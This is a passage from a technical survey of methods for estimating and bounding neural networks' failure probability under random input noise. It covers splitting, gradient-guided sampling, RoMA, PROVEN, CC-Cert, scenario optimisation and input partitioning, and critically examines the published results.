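Tit and colleagues compared the test with ERAN, an exact verifier, on 225 cases involving the ACAS Xu networks, using two samples, 40 moves and a tolerance of 10⁻⁵⁰. The test certified all 107 cases that ERAN certified, but also 9 of the 112 cases where ERAN had found that the property did not hold. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions. They attribute the nine false certificates to a tolerance that was not low enough.

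That explanation is hard to believe for all nine. These networks have five inputs, so a failing cube that fills 10⁻⁵⁰ of the input box would have sides only 10⁻¹⁰ as long as the box's. 32-bit arithmetic usually can't distinguish inputs that close together. It seems more likely that the samples never reached larger failing regions, though some of the failing regions may be that small, or ERAN may have made errors.

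On MNIST, they compared the test with DeepPoly, using a tolerance of 10⁻³⁵. DeepPoly is a fast verifier that can prove robustness but often fails to do so for inputs that are robust.

| L∞ radius | Proved robust by DeepPoly | Certified by the last-particle test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

If DeepPoly and the sampling both work as intended, the share of images with no failures lies between the two columns, apart from chance rejections. The gap is wide at the larger radii. Images in it may be robust ones that DeepPoly couldn't verify or ones with very rare failures, and the table can't show how many there are of each.

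The test also ran on ImageNet classifiers, with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵, two samples and 20 moves per round. At a radius of 0.02, it certified 71% of images for MobileNet and 81% for ResNet50, averaging about 1,400 to 1,500 evaluations per image. But ImageNet inputs have about 150,000 dimensions, and 20 random moves may not take a copy far enough from the original for it to act as a new sample.

### Using gradients to move the samples

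Random steps in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely lower the margin by much. The gradient shows which direction lowers the margin fastest, and computing it takes little more work than running the network. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use the gradient to guide the steps.

Gradient methods work badly with hard cutoffs, so they replace the levels with smooth weights. Each input x gets the weight

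exp( −β · max(m(x), 0) ).

At β = 0 every input has weight 1, and the weighted distribution is the input model. As β grows, inputs that the network classifies correctly lose weight, while failures keep a weight of 1. In the limit only failures have any weight, and the average weight under the input model equals p. The algorithm raises β in stages and multiplies the ratios between successive average weights, much as splitting multiplies conditional probabilities. At each stage it replaces some low-weight samples with copies of others, then moves all the samples.

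Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generates the moves. It treats the sample like a ball on a surface that rises as the margin grows and as the noise becomes less probable. Each move gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a few short steps, and accepts or rejects the end point. A simpler variant, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, takes a single step per move.

The estimate is unbiased and approaches p as the number of samples grows, but unlike the 2021 test, this method has no stated error probability for a finite run.

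On one MNIST image with uniform noise of radius 0.15, the reference value of p was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Splitting needed about 500 moves per level before its average estimate matched the reference, and with too few moves its estimates were far too low. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the gradient method, needed ten moves per level and varied much less between runs. The reference isn't an independent check because it came from a very large run of the gradient method, although the other methods approached the same value as their moves increased.

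Increasing the radius by 20%, to 0.18, multiplied the MNIST network's violation probability p by about 600 million, to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. For failures this rare, a small mistake in the assumed size of the noise can affect the estimate much more than sampling error does.

Tit and colleagues also tested one ImageNet image on each of two networks. For ResNet18, the reference probability was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, but splitting returned zero even when they used more samples and moves. For MobileNetV2, the reference probability was 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹, and both splitting and a random-step version of the new algorithm clearly underestimated it. Splitting might have done better with more samples, since they used at most 512 on ImageNet, far fewer than the 10,000 Webb and colleagues used on smaller networks.

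These results cast doubt on the ImageNet certificates of 2021, which also relied on a few random steps. Underestimating p in that test leads to a false certificate. The algorithms, images and radii differ, so these results don't show that any particular certificate is wrong, but I want to see the test repeated with many more steps.

The simpler Langevin version was slightly more efficient than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST, which suggests that the automatic tuning of the path length could be improved. Both versions need access to the network's gradients. If those gradients are masked, as in Goodfellow's counterexample to CLEVER, they no longer guide the moves, and mixing may be slow.

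Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use gradients differently, in an adversarial attack that finds where failures are likely. Importance sampling then draws more inputs from those places and gives each one a smaller weight to correct for the extra draws. They acknowledge that the method depends on the attack working and that it can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet's. In high dimensions, a few draws with enormous weights can also dominate an importance sampling estimate.

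### Extrapolating from a fitted curve

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) fits a normal curve to the highest wrong-label score from each ordinary draw, so it doesn't need to search for rare failures. It counts a failure only if a wrong label's confidence is above a chosen threshold. Levy and Katz use 60%, so a perturbed image that gets the wrong label with 40% confidence doesn't count as a failure. The method usually draws 1,000 inputs and checks the fit with the Anderson–Darling test. If the scores don't fit, it transforms both the scores and the threshold with the Box–Cox formula, which replaces each value x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln x if λ = 0, and tests again. If the scores still don't fit, it stops without an estimate.

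In one of the paper's examples, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated failure probability is about 4%. At that rate, the 10,000 inputs drawn for this image would have produced around 400 failures, which the tester could have counted directly.

The curve is more useful when no draw fails, but then the result is much less reliable. Suppose the threshold lies six estimated standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of one in a billion. Even if the scores are exactly normal, estimating the mean and standard deviation from 1,000 draws gives a 95% range from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁹. If the scores instead follow Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is nearly normal but has slightly heavier tails, the true probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁷,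 400 times the estimate. A test of fit on 1,000 draws would usually miss the difference, although Levy and Katz say the Anderson–Darling test guarantees the soundness of the scores.

Levy and Katz tried RoMA on a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10. Only 1,282 of the 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores before transformation. After it, RoMA returned an answer for 90% of images at a radius of 0.04 and 82% over a range of radii. It failed more often when the radius was very small or very large. They suspect that the scores are then close to uniform, with almost no variation at small radii and a mix of all labels at large ones.

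The best evidence for RoMA comes from problems with exact answers. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared it with an exact counting algorithm on ACAS Xu networks and found differences of at most 1%. Levy and Perl cite a similar check on sentences with random character errors, in which RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, against exact values of 94.61% and 93.84%. The estimates were accurate even though scores under this kind of noise often fail the normality test. But the failure rates in this check were close to 6%, which a tester can measure by counting, and an error of a fraction of a percentage point at that level doesn't show that the method can distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻⁵.

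Levy and Perl nevertheless propose using RoMA to certify an automatic braking system at a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They say the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance. For a margin of error of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. When the scores don't fit a normal curve, they suggest narrowing or changing the set of perturbations until they do. The certificate then applies only to the new set, which may leave out the disturbances that made the test necessary.

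### How a run can miss failures

Splitting is most likely to miss a failure region when the margin stays high until very close to it. Suppose a network has two failure regions. The margin falls gradually towards the first, which has probability 10⁻⁹. The second has probability 10⁻⁶, but the margin falls towards it only within a small surrounding zone of probability 10⁻⁵.

About 90% of runs with 10,000 samples have no initial draw in that zone. If the moves are too short to jump into it, those runs return about 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times too low. The other 10% return about 10⁻⁵ on average, which is ten times too high. The estimator is unbiased because the average over all runs is correct, but a typical run is far from the right answer. This is why estimates of rare events are so often too low.

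Arief, Cen and colleagues, who study the safety of autonomous vehicles, warn that rare failures can lead to serious underestimates that are hard to detect. A tester can use several checks:

- **Repeat the whole run with new random draws.** Webb and colleagues used 30 runs. In the example above, five runs would all miss the larger region 61% of the time, and 30 runs would all miss it 5% of the time.
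- **Increase the number of moves until the estimate stops changing.** If doubling the moves raises the estimate tenfold, the samples had not mixed.
- **Compare with plain sampling at larger radii.** The tester starts at a radius where failures are common enough to count, then reduces it in steps. Agreement at 10⁻⁶ is good evidence that the code works, but mixing may still break down at 10⁻¹⁶.
- **Run an attack.** If it finds a failure after splitting has returned zero, the tester can sample closely around that point to see whether the failing region is large enough to matter.
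- **Try a network with a known answer.** An exact verifier or a deliberately planted failure can expose errors that every repeated run shares.

Repeated runs cannot replace the other checks. The ten last-particle runs on ACAS Xu agreed on every decision, including the nine false certificates.

Recent work in engineering reliability aims to keep samples from collecting in one place. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, observe that samples can become trapped in one region when failures lie in several, which makes the estimate inaccurate. Their method chooses the intermediate levels so that samples remain in several directions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with adaptive importance sampling for the same kind of problem, and notes that too few samples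 at each level can make the estimate very inaccurate. Both methods are promising for neural networks, but keeping samples in several directions is much harder with 150,000 inputs than with a handful, and the estimate will still omit any region that no sample has come near.

*SCARCE* adds an upper bound and stopping rules to splitting. The bound uses a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises as the run continues. The sequential test that lets a tester check results after every draw uses the same property. An upper bound would be more useful to a safety engineer than an estimate that is usually too low, if the bound's assumptions hold when the samples mix poorly.

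## Bounding the failure rate with concentration inequalities

A concentration inequality limits the probability that a sum of many random quantities is far from its mean. Testers who count failures among randomly perturbed inputs apply Hoeffding's inequality to those samples, but concentration inequalities can also be applied to the noise itself. When the margin is close to linear in the inputs, this gives an upper bound on the violation probability p without sampling any perturbed inputs.

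### The Cramér–Chernoff bound

The starting point is Markov's inequality. If Z is never negative and a is positive, then

P( Z ≥ a ) ≤ E[Z] / a.

If Z reached a more often than this, those draws alone would push the average above E[Z]. The inequality is weak because it uses only the average. The Cramér–Chernoff method strengthens it by applying it to e^(tS) instead of S, for some positive number t:

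P( S ≥ a ) = P( e^(tS) ≥ e^(ta) ) ≤ e^(−ta) · E[e^(tS)].

This holds for every positive t, so the user can choose the t that gives the smallest bound. The exponential also turns a sum into a product, and the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values.

Suppose the margin is exactly linear. It equals m at the starting input and m + w₁e₁ + … + w_d e_d after noise e, where the eᵢ are independent and uniform between −r and r. The network fails when the drop in the margin, S = −Σ wᵢeᵢ, is at least m.

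1. For each input, E[exp(−t·wᵢ·eᵢ)] ≤ exp(t²wᵢ²r²/2).
2. Multiplying these together gives E[e^(tS)] ≤ exp(t²r²‖w‖₂²/2), where ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights.
3. The Cramér–Chernoff bound is then p ≤ exp(−tm + t²r²‖w‖₂²/2).
4. The right-hand side is smallest at t = m/(r²‖w‖₂²), which gives

p ≤ exp( −m² / (2r²‖w‖₂²) ).

Step 1 holds for any mean-zero noise between −r and r, so the result covers all such noise as long as the inputs vary independently. For uniform noise, we can replace the 2 in step 1 with 6, which triples the final exponent.

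A worst-case guarantee for the same margin needs r‖w‖₁ < m, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

### 784 equal weights

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose every weight is 1 and the margin at the starting image is 7.84. Then ‖w‖₁ is 784 and ‖w‖₂ is 28. The table gives the largest radius each calculation allows for a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

| Calculation | Radius | Multiple of worst-case radius |
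|---|---|---|
| Worst-case guarantee | 0.010 | 1 |
| Bound for any independent noise within the radius | 0.065 | 6.5 |
| Sharper bound for uniform noise | 0.113 | 11.3 |
| Normal approximation for uniform noise, nearly exact here | 0.130 | 13.0 |

The gain arises because, with independent noise, most of the upward and downward pixel movements cancel. At a radius of 0.065, the margin would drop by 51 if all 784 pixels moved by the full amount in the harmful direction, but under independent noise the standard deviation of the drop is only about 1.05. The true failure rate at that radius is less than one in ten trillion, so the bound of 10⁻⁴ is valid but very loose.

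With n equal weights, the largest possible drop grows in proportion to n and the typical drop in proportion to √n. At this tolerance, the general bound multiplies the worst-case radius by √n/4.29, which is about 13 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 inputs). With 18 or fewer equal weights, the multiple is below 1, so the worst-case guarantee is the better choice. The multiple also falls below 1 for a large image if a few weights are much larger than the rest.

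Cancellation also depends on the pixels varying independently. If the noise has the same value throughout each 4-by-4 block of pixels, only 49 independent quantities remain and the multiple falls from 6.5 to 1.6. If every pixel gets brighter or darker by the same amount, nothing cancels, and a shift drawn uniformly between −0.065 and 0.065 makes this network fail 42% of the time. Applying the formula without checking for independence would have given a failure rate of at most 0.01%.

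### PROVEN: straight lines around a curved margin

Real networks are not linear, but verifiers use bound propagation to compute linear functions that bound the margin from above and below. *PROVEN* (Weng et al., 2019) combines these bounds with a concentration inequality.

Let m_L and m_U be linear functions with m_L(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ m_U(x) for every x within the radius. Whenever the network fails, m_L is also zero or negative, and whenever m_U is zero or negative, the network fails. So

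P( m_U(X) ≤ 0 ) ≤ p ≤ P( m_L(X) ≤ 0 ).

If m_L has weights w_L and the value μ_L at the starting input, the earlier derivation gives

p ≤ exp( −μ_L² / (2r²‖w_L‖₂²) ), provided that μ_L ≥ 0.

If μ_L is negative, the method gives no useful bound. With few inputs, the tester can compute the exact distribution of m_L(X) instead of using the inequality, which gives a tighter bound.

For the two-input example network at radius 1.5, the ReLU that contains x₂ is always active. The other can be in either state, so bound propagation replaces it with the straight line that joins its values at the two edges of the box. This gives

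m_L(x) = 1.5 + x₂ − x₁.

The true violation probability is 2.1%. The exact distribution of m_L gives an upper bound of 12.5%, and the concentration inequality gives one of 78%. The first increase comes from replacing the curved margin with a line, and the second from using a general inequality on only two inputs, where there is almost no cancellation.

The published bound also covers only one rival label at a time. To bound the chance that any rival wins, the tester adds the bounds for all of them, so nine bounds of 0.01% give a total bound of 0.09%.

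Weng and colleagues searched for the largest radius at which the bound on the failure rate was at most 0.01% and compared it with the worst-case radius from the same linear functions. They averaged the results over 10 images for the fully connected networks and 100 for the convolutional ones. Brightness was measured on a scale of length 1. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | Worst-case radius | Radius for p ≤ 0.01% | Gain |
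|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 1.8× |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 1.3× |
| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, arctan units | 0.0375 | 0.1311 | 3.5× |
| MNIST, residual network | 0.0175 | 0.0183 | 1.0× |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 1.1× |
| TinyImageNet, 7-layer convolutional | 0.0725 | 0.0737 | 1.0× |

The 99.99% in these results is the guaranteed share of noisy inputs that keep their label against the chosen rival, although the paper describes it as a confidence level. The guarantee involves no sampling, so for bounded noise its error probability is zero. The paper also describes the noise as confined to the worst-case radius, where the network cannot fail. Presumably the noise grew with the radius being tested, as the theorem requires.

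The gains are far below what cancellation allows for a linear margin, and they shrink as networks get deeper. The certified radius barely depends on the tolerance. For a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, it was 0.00264 when 99.99% of noisy inputs had to keep their label, and 0.00265 when only 5% had to. Loosening the tolerance helps so little because the linear functions move further from the real margin as the radius grows, until μ_L reaches zero and the bound certifies nothing at any tolerance. On the example network, this happens at radius 2, where the true violation probability is only 12.5%.

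Better linear functions therefore increase both the worst-case radius and the further gain possible from the probability argument. In the 2018 version of *PROVEN*, the radius for a three-layer MNIST network grew by 8% with one bounding method and 47% with a more flexible one. Once the linear functions exist, the extra computation is only a few more search steps.

Anderson and Sojoudi found the same limit in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* when they tested PROVEN at larger radii. For a three-layer MNIST network and a tolerance of 0.1%, PROVEN's lower bound on the margin was 44 at the worst-case radius of 0.024, −111 at 0.05 and −729 at 0.1. Their own sampling method certified the network at all three radii.

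### Noise outside the method's assumptions

*PROVEN* also gives a formula for Gaussian noise, but it is only approximate because the linear functions are valid only within the radius, which Gaussian noise can exceed. Weng and colleagues therefore limit the standard deviation to a third of the radius, so that 99.7% of the noise falls inside.

That percentage applies to a single pixel. With 784 independent pixels at that standard deviation, the chance that all stay within the radius is 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or about 12%. So for 88% of draws, the linear functions may not bound the margin. A tester can correct the bound by adding the probability that a draw leaves the box. To keep that probability below 0.005% for an MNIST image, the standard deviation must be at most about r/5.4.

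The paper also says that its bound for bounded noise extends to correlated noise if the weighted sum is symmetric around zero. This is not true in general. The shared brightness shift satisfies that condition, but under it the network with 784 equal weights fails 42% of the time, while the bound is 0.01%.

Weng and colleagues also attacked 100 correctly classified images with uniform noise and with coin-flip noise, which moves each pixel up or down by the full radius at random. Both kinds of noise perturb each pixel independently, but on a small convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.25, uniform noise succeeded on 25% of the images and coin-flip noise on 72%. The general bound is so loose for uniform noise because it must also cover coin-flip noise, which has three times the variance.

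Anderson and Sojoudi cite these figures as misclassification rates. But the attack used up to 300,000 samples and seems to have counted as a success if at least one of them fooled the network, so the violation probabilities may be far lower than these figures.

### Estimating how far the output moves

Couellan (2021), in *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Feed-forward Neural Networks*, bounds how far the network's output moves under input noise, instead of bounding the network's margin. The method follows the noise through the network, using estimates of how strongly the output varies near each training point. It then uses a Cramér–Chernoff argument to bound the probability that the output moves more than a chosen threshold τ from its noise-free value.

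In the simplest case, the network has one output F, which is linear near x with gradient g. The earlier derivation, doubled to cover movement in both directions, gives

P( |F(x + e) − F(x)| ≥ τ ) ≤ 2·exp( −τ² / (2r²‖g‖₂²) ).

To keep this below a tolerance η, the gradient must satisfy

‖g‖₂ ≤ τ / ( r·√(2 ln(2/η)) ).

With τ = 0.5, r = 0.1 and η = 1%, the gradient's length must be at most about 1.5. A developer can add a penalty to the training loss whenever the gradient is longer than that. Couellan also regularizes training with the condition derived from the tail bound, so that the network's output varies less around its training points.

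An earlier version, *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Deep Neural Networks*, tested the estimate on three public regression datasets, and the 2021 paper adds convolutional networks and more datasets. Both report that the estimates match the observed robustness very well. This is plausible because local approximations often describe typical noise accurately. In *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, Diamzon and Venturi (2025) replaced the activation functions of leaky-ReLU networks (whose units shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero) with linear approximations. They found that the output statistics were accurate even for large perturbations.

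Still, measuring variation at training points only yields an estimate, so the resulting bound isn't guaranteed to hold. For example, a network with one relevant input x₁ might have the margin 3 − 6·ReLU(x₁ − 1). At x₁ = 0 the slope is zero, so a bound based on that slope puts the probability of any change in the margin at zero, whatever the noise radius. But with uniform noise of radius 2, the network fails on one draw in eight, when x₁ is at least 1.5. The network may also be steeper around a new input than around any training point. Comparing the bound with failure frequencies observed in a test would expose errors this large, but it can't rule them out for failures too rare to observe.

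To guarantee a bound, we need the largest change in the margin that each input can cause within the radius, whatever the values of the other inputs. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to nonlinear functions, turns those changes into a valid tail bound. For the two-input example network at radius 2, x₁ can change the margin by up to 6 and x₂ by up to 4. The resulting bound on the violation probability is 82%, while the true value is 12.5%. On a real network, finding the largest changes, or safe upper limits for them, is itself a verification problem.

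### From output movement to labels

The movement of the output may be exactly what the user wants to bound for a regression network, but not for a classifier. Anderson and Sojoudi point out that concentration bounds on output deviation don't immediately give a meaningful certificate of a classifier's robustness. The label stays the same if all the scores rise by 10, but a tiny movement can change it if the top two scores are 4.1 and 4.0.

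Their example shows that even a good description of the outputs can fail to certify a safe network. The network has two outputs and replaces negative inputs with zero, so its second output is never negative and always meets the safety requirement of staying at or above −0.5. They sampled outputs and found a small circle that should contain at least 90% of them. A substantial part of the circle lay below −0.5, so it could not certify the network.

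One solution is to apply the tail bound directly to the margin. Another is to use the half-gap condition from PRoA (Zhang et al.), which limits the change in each label's probability.

### CC-Cert: sampling the exponential

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, start from the half-gap condition and use it for rotations, brightness changes and other image transformations. Let Z be the largest change in any label's probability after a random transformation, and let d be half the gap between the top two probabilities on the original image. The label can change only if Z ≥ d, so

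p ≤ P( Z ≥ d ) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td).

For a linear margin with independent noise, algebra gives a limit on the expected value. For a network under rotation no such formula exists, so CC-Cert estimates it:

1. Draw 200 random transformations of the image and compute Z for each.
2. For each of 500 values of t between 0.0001 and 10,000, average e^(tZ) over the 200 draws and divide by e^(td).
3. Keep the smallest of the 500 results.
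4. Repeat the first three steps 30 times, keep the largest of the 30 results and divide it by 0.9.
5. Certify the image if the answer is below the tolerance.

This takes 6,000 network evaluations per image and needs no access to the weights. It also certifies the original network, whereas smoothing methods certify a slower one that averages predictions over many altered copies of the image.

The danger is that a sample average of e^(tZ) can be far below the true expected value, in which case the result is not an upper bound. Pautov and colleagues prove that, with n draws in each of k batches and a final division by δ, the chance of such an underestimate is at most

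( 1 / (1 + n(1 − δ)²/C²) )^k,

where C is the standard deviation of e^(tZ) divided by its mean. They assume that C is about 1 and that the distribution of e^(tZ) is positively skewed. With their settings the chance is then (1/3)³⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The assumption about C fails in the cases that matter. Suppose one transformation in 10,000 changes the label, and for all the others Z stays 0.1 below d. The 6,000 draws miss every failure 55% of the time. When that happens, the formula with t = 10,000 returns about 10⁻⁴³⁴, although p is 10⁻⁴. In this example C is about 100, because the rare failures contribute almost all of the expected value. With C = 100, the theorem bounds the chance of an underestimate at 99%, which is correct but useless. The theorem also assumes that t is fixed, but the algorithm chooses the t that gives the lowest result in each batch.

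If none of the 6,000 draws comes within about 0.0023 of the threshold, the formula always gives a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. Without the assumption about C, 6,000 draws that all stay below the threshold support only p ≤ 0.077% at 99% confidence. Pautov and colleagues say that CC-Cert gets better bounds than Clopper–Pearson from fewer samples because it uses the distribution of Z as well as the count of failures. Z adds useful information but can't reveal a failure region that no draw has reached. All n draws miss a failure region of probability 1/n about 37% of the time, however the tester analyzes them. The improvement therefore depends on the assumption about C.

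The table gives their results for an ordinarily trained network on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The second column shows the share of images the network classified correctly at every setting on a grid.

| Transformation | Correct on whole grid | Certified at 10⁻⁴ | Certified at 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | 58.4% | 55.2% | 47.8% |
| Contrast, up to 40% | 91.6% | 69.6% | 62.4% |
| Rotation, up to 10° | 73.4% | 71.0% | 64.6% |
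| Translation, up to 20% | 40.4% | 35.2% | 28.0% |
| Scaling and brightness together | 10.2% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

Pautov and colleagues take the small gaps between the columns as evidence that their bounds are tight. But a grid search can also miss failures, so agreement between the columns doesn't show that a failure rate is below 10⁻¹⁰.

The last row is more worrying because more images received certificates than passed the grid search. At least one image therefore has a certified failure rate below 10⁻¹⁰ but fails at one of the grid settings. For the same pair of transformations on MNIST, the ordinarily trained network had two more certified images than images that passed the grid search. False certificates seem much the likeliest explanation, although a failure could in theory occur at a grid point and occupy almost no space around it.

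The experiments are more convincing as evidence that training on transformed images improves robustness. On MNIST with rotations of up to 50°, CC-Cert certified 11.6% of images at a failure probability bound of 10⁻¹⁰ for the ordinary network and 97.0% for one trained on transformed images. The grid search gave almost the same difference, 18.8% against 98.0%, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption.

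*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) uses CC-Cert to evaluate compressed networks and describes the result as a high-confidence guarantee.

### Choosing between the three methods

| Method | Proved | Estimated | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PROVEN*, bounded noise | An upper limit on the failure probability for each rival label | Nothing | Each pixel's noise is independent, has mean zero and stays within the radius |
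| Couellan | A tail bound on output movement, given the network's local variation | The local variation, from training points | The variation is no greater at new inputs or elsewhere within the noise |
| Pautov and colleagues | A limit on the chance of underestimating the bound, given C | The expected value of e^(tZ), from 6,000 draws | C is about 1 |

For independent pixel noise, a tester who already runs a verifier should try PROVEN, since it adds little computation and its result is proven when the noise is bounded. If its bound is too loose, the tester can instead count failures among random draws. Counting also works for correlated noise, because the pixels within a draw don't have to be independent of each other as long as the draws are. Couellan's estimate is more useful for guiding training than for certifying a finished network. A tester who uses CC-Cert should also report the number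 of draws and the Clopper–Pearson bound from the same 6,000 results, which is valid for any value of C.

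## Bounding the failure rate with constraints and partitions of the input space

PROVEN's bounds become useless at larger radii because a single linear function describes the margin over the whole box of noise. A tester can avoid this by sampling the network's real outputs and fitting a set to them, which gives a guarantee at a stated confidence. The tester can also cut the box into pieces small enough for a verifier to settle one by one. This gives certain bounds on the violation probability p, but it only works with few inputs.

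### Chance constraints

A chance constraint is a condition that must hold with probability at least 1 − η. The margin quantile q_η is the solution to a small optimisation problem with one such constraint:

maximise t, subject to P( m(X) ≥ t ) ≥ 1 − η.

Checking this constraint exactly requires the full distribution of the margin, which nobody can write down for a large network. Scenario optimisation draws N random inputs and replaces the chance constraint with one ordinary constraint for each draw:

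maximise t, subject to m(xⱼ) ≥ t for j = 1, …, N.

The solution is the smallest sampled margin. It is higher than q_η only if all N draws miss the lowest part of the distribution, so the zero-failure formula, ln α / ln(1 − η), gives the number of draws the tester needs.

On the example network with uniform noise of radius 1.5, the 3% quantile of the margin is 0.3, so the network meets a tolerance of 3%. With α = 1%, the tester needs 152 draws. The smallest of 152 margins is typically about −0.8, and only 4% of runs give a positive lower bound. The bound is valid, but this network nearly always fails the test when it should pass, because a single failing draw makes the minimum zero or negative.

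*SAVER* (2024) describes a Python toolbox that uses sampling to test whether a network's output stays in a chosen safe set with a required probability. The paper distinguishes scenario methods that bound this probability directly from methods that first find a ball likely to enclose the output.

### Fitting a set to the outputs

Anderson and Sojoudi combine the two approaches. They call an output y safe if aᵀy + b ≥ 0, so the safe set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For a classifier and one rival label, this quantity is the correct label's score minus the rival's, and a tie counts as safe. Their procedure has four steps:

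1. Choose a family of sets, such as balls with any centre and size.
2. Draw N inputs and run the network on each.
3. Among the sets that contain all N outputs, find the one whose least safe point is as safe as possible. A penalty λ can make the search prefer smaller sets.
4. Certify the network if that least safe point is safe.

For a ball with centre c and radius R, the least safe point has the value aᵀc + b − R‖a‖₂.

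If the optimisation problem is convex and the family has k adjustable parameters, it is enough to draw

N ≥ (2/η) · ( ln(1/α) + k )

inputs. With probability at least 1 − α, the fitted set then contains at least a fraction 1 − η of the network's random outputs, and the value at its least safe point is a valid lower bound on the quantile. The size of the network does not appear in the formula. The number of parameters does, because the optimiser chooses the set after seeing the samples, and a more flexible family can fit them too closely.

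A disc has three parameters, so with η = 5% and α = 0.001%, the formula gives 581 draws. Anderson and Sojoudi used this many draws to test a neural controller for a system of ten connected nodes, in which each connection could fail at random. The least safe point of the fitted disc had the value 0.0058 with no size penalty and 0.0054 with a penalty of λ = 1, so both runs gave a certificate. With λ = 100, the value was −0.0061 and the run gave no certificate. A tester who wants a certificate should therefore keep the penalty small.

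If the family consists of half-spaces and there is no size penalty, the closed-form solution is the smallest sampled value of aᵀy + b. For η = 0.1% and α = 0.001%, the formula for this case requires 25,026 draws, while the zero-failure formula requires 11,508.

The parameter count matters much more for methods that fit a function of the input. DeepPAC, which fits linear functions to the network's margins, would need about 14 million draws for a ten-class MNIST network at the same settings.

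The closed form also measures the margin by which the network passes. In every setting Anderson and Sojoudi tested, though, it certified the same share of images as an older test that only checks whether any draw fails.

The guarantee requires independent samples from the noise distribution that the network will encounter. If the tester knows only that this distribution is one of q candidates, Anderson and Sojoudi run the procedure on each candidate with error probability α/q and keep the lowest result.

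### The comparison with PROVEN

Anderson and Sojoudi compared the smallest sampled margin with PROVEN's lower bound on the same quantile. The table gives some of their results for uniform noise, averaged over 10 images for the image classifiers and over 100 random networks for the linear ones.

| Network | L∞ radius | PROVEN | Smallest sampled margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 ReLUs | 0.01 | 24.5 | 14.1 |
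| | 0.1 | −42.1 | 10.3 |
| | 0.5 | −404 | −7.2 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 tanh units | 0.005 | 7.8 | 19.0 |
| | 0.05 | −1,770 | 17.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 ReLUs | 0.001 | 48.8 | 33.3 |
| | 0.01 | −8,717 | 32.6 |
| Random linear classifiers | 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| | 0.5 | −1.06 | −0.29 |

Sampling often still certifies the nonlinear networks at radii where PROVEN's bounds are far below zero. The two methods nearly agree for linear classifiers, which need no approximation.

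The first row can't be a like-for-like comparison, though. It implies that 99.9% of noisy inputs have a margin of at least 24.5 on average, but in the same experiment the smallest of only 101 draws averaged 14.3. Two correct methods applied to the same images and rival labels would almost never disagree in that direction by so much. Perhaps the randomly chosen images or labels differed, or the two programs scaled the margin differently. Anderson and Sojoudi say that PROVEN is tighter at small radii, but these figures don't establish that. The gaps at larger radii are too big for the same problem to explain easily.

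An average can also hide failures. On a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 units per layer, the average sampled bound at radius 0.5 was 4.8, but only 80% of the images received a certificate.

### Cutting the input space into pieces

A verifier that can't prove anything about a large box may succeed on smaller boxes inside it. Suppose it proves that every input in some boxes is safe and that every input in some others fails. Then

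total probability of the failing boxes ≤ p ≤ 1 − total probability of the safe boxes.

The width of this interval is the probability of the boxes that remain undecided. No sampling is involved, so there is no error probability.

For the example network with uniform noise of radius 2, two vertical cuts at x₁ = 7/6 and x₁ = 11/6 give three strips:

- The left strip holds 19/24 of the probability, and every point in it is safe, apart from a corner point of probability zero.
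- The middle strip holds 4/24, and the failure boundary crosses it diagonally.
- The right strip holds 1/24, and every point in it fails.

The violation probability is therefore between 1/24 and 5/24, and the true value is 3/24.

The tester tightens the interval by cutting the middle strip into quarters. The boundary passes through two of them, which remain undecided. Of the other two, one is safe and one fails. Quartering the undecided boxes tightens the interval further.

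| Rounds of quartering | Boxes in total | Undecided boxes | Interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 4.2% to 20.8% |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 8.3% to 16.7% |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 10.4% to 14.6% |
| 3 | 24 | 8 | 11.5% to 13.5% |

Each round halves the width of the interval and doubles the number of boxes. After eight rounds, the interval is less than 0.1 percentage points wide and there are 768 boxes, few enough that the computation is trivial.

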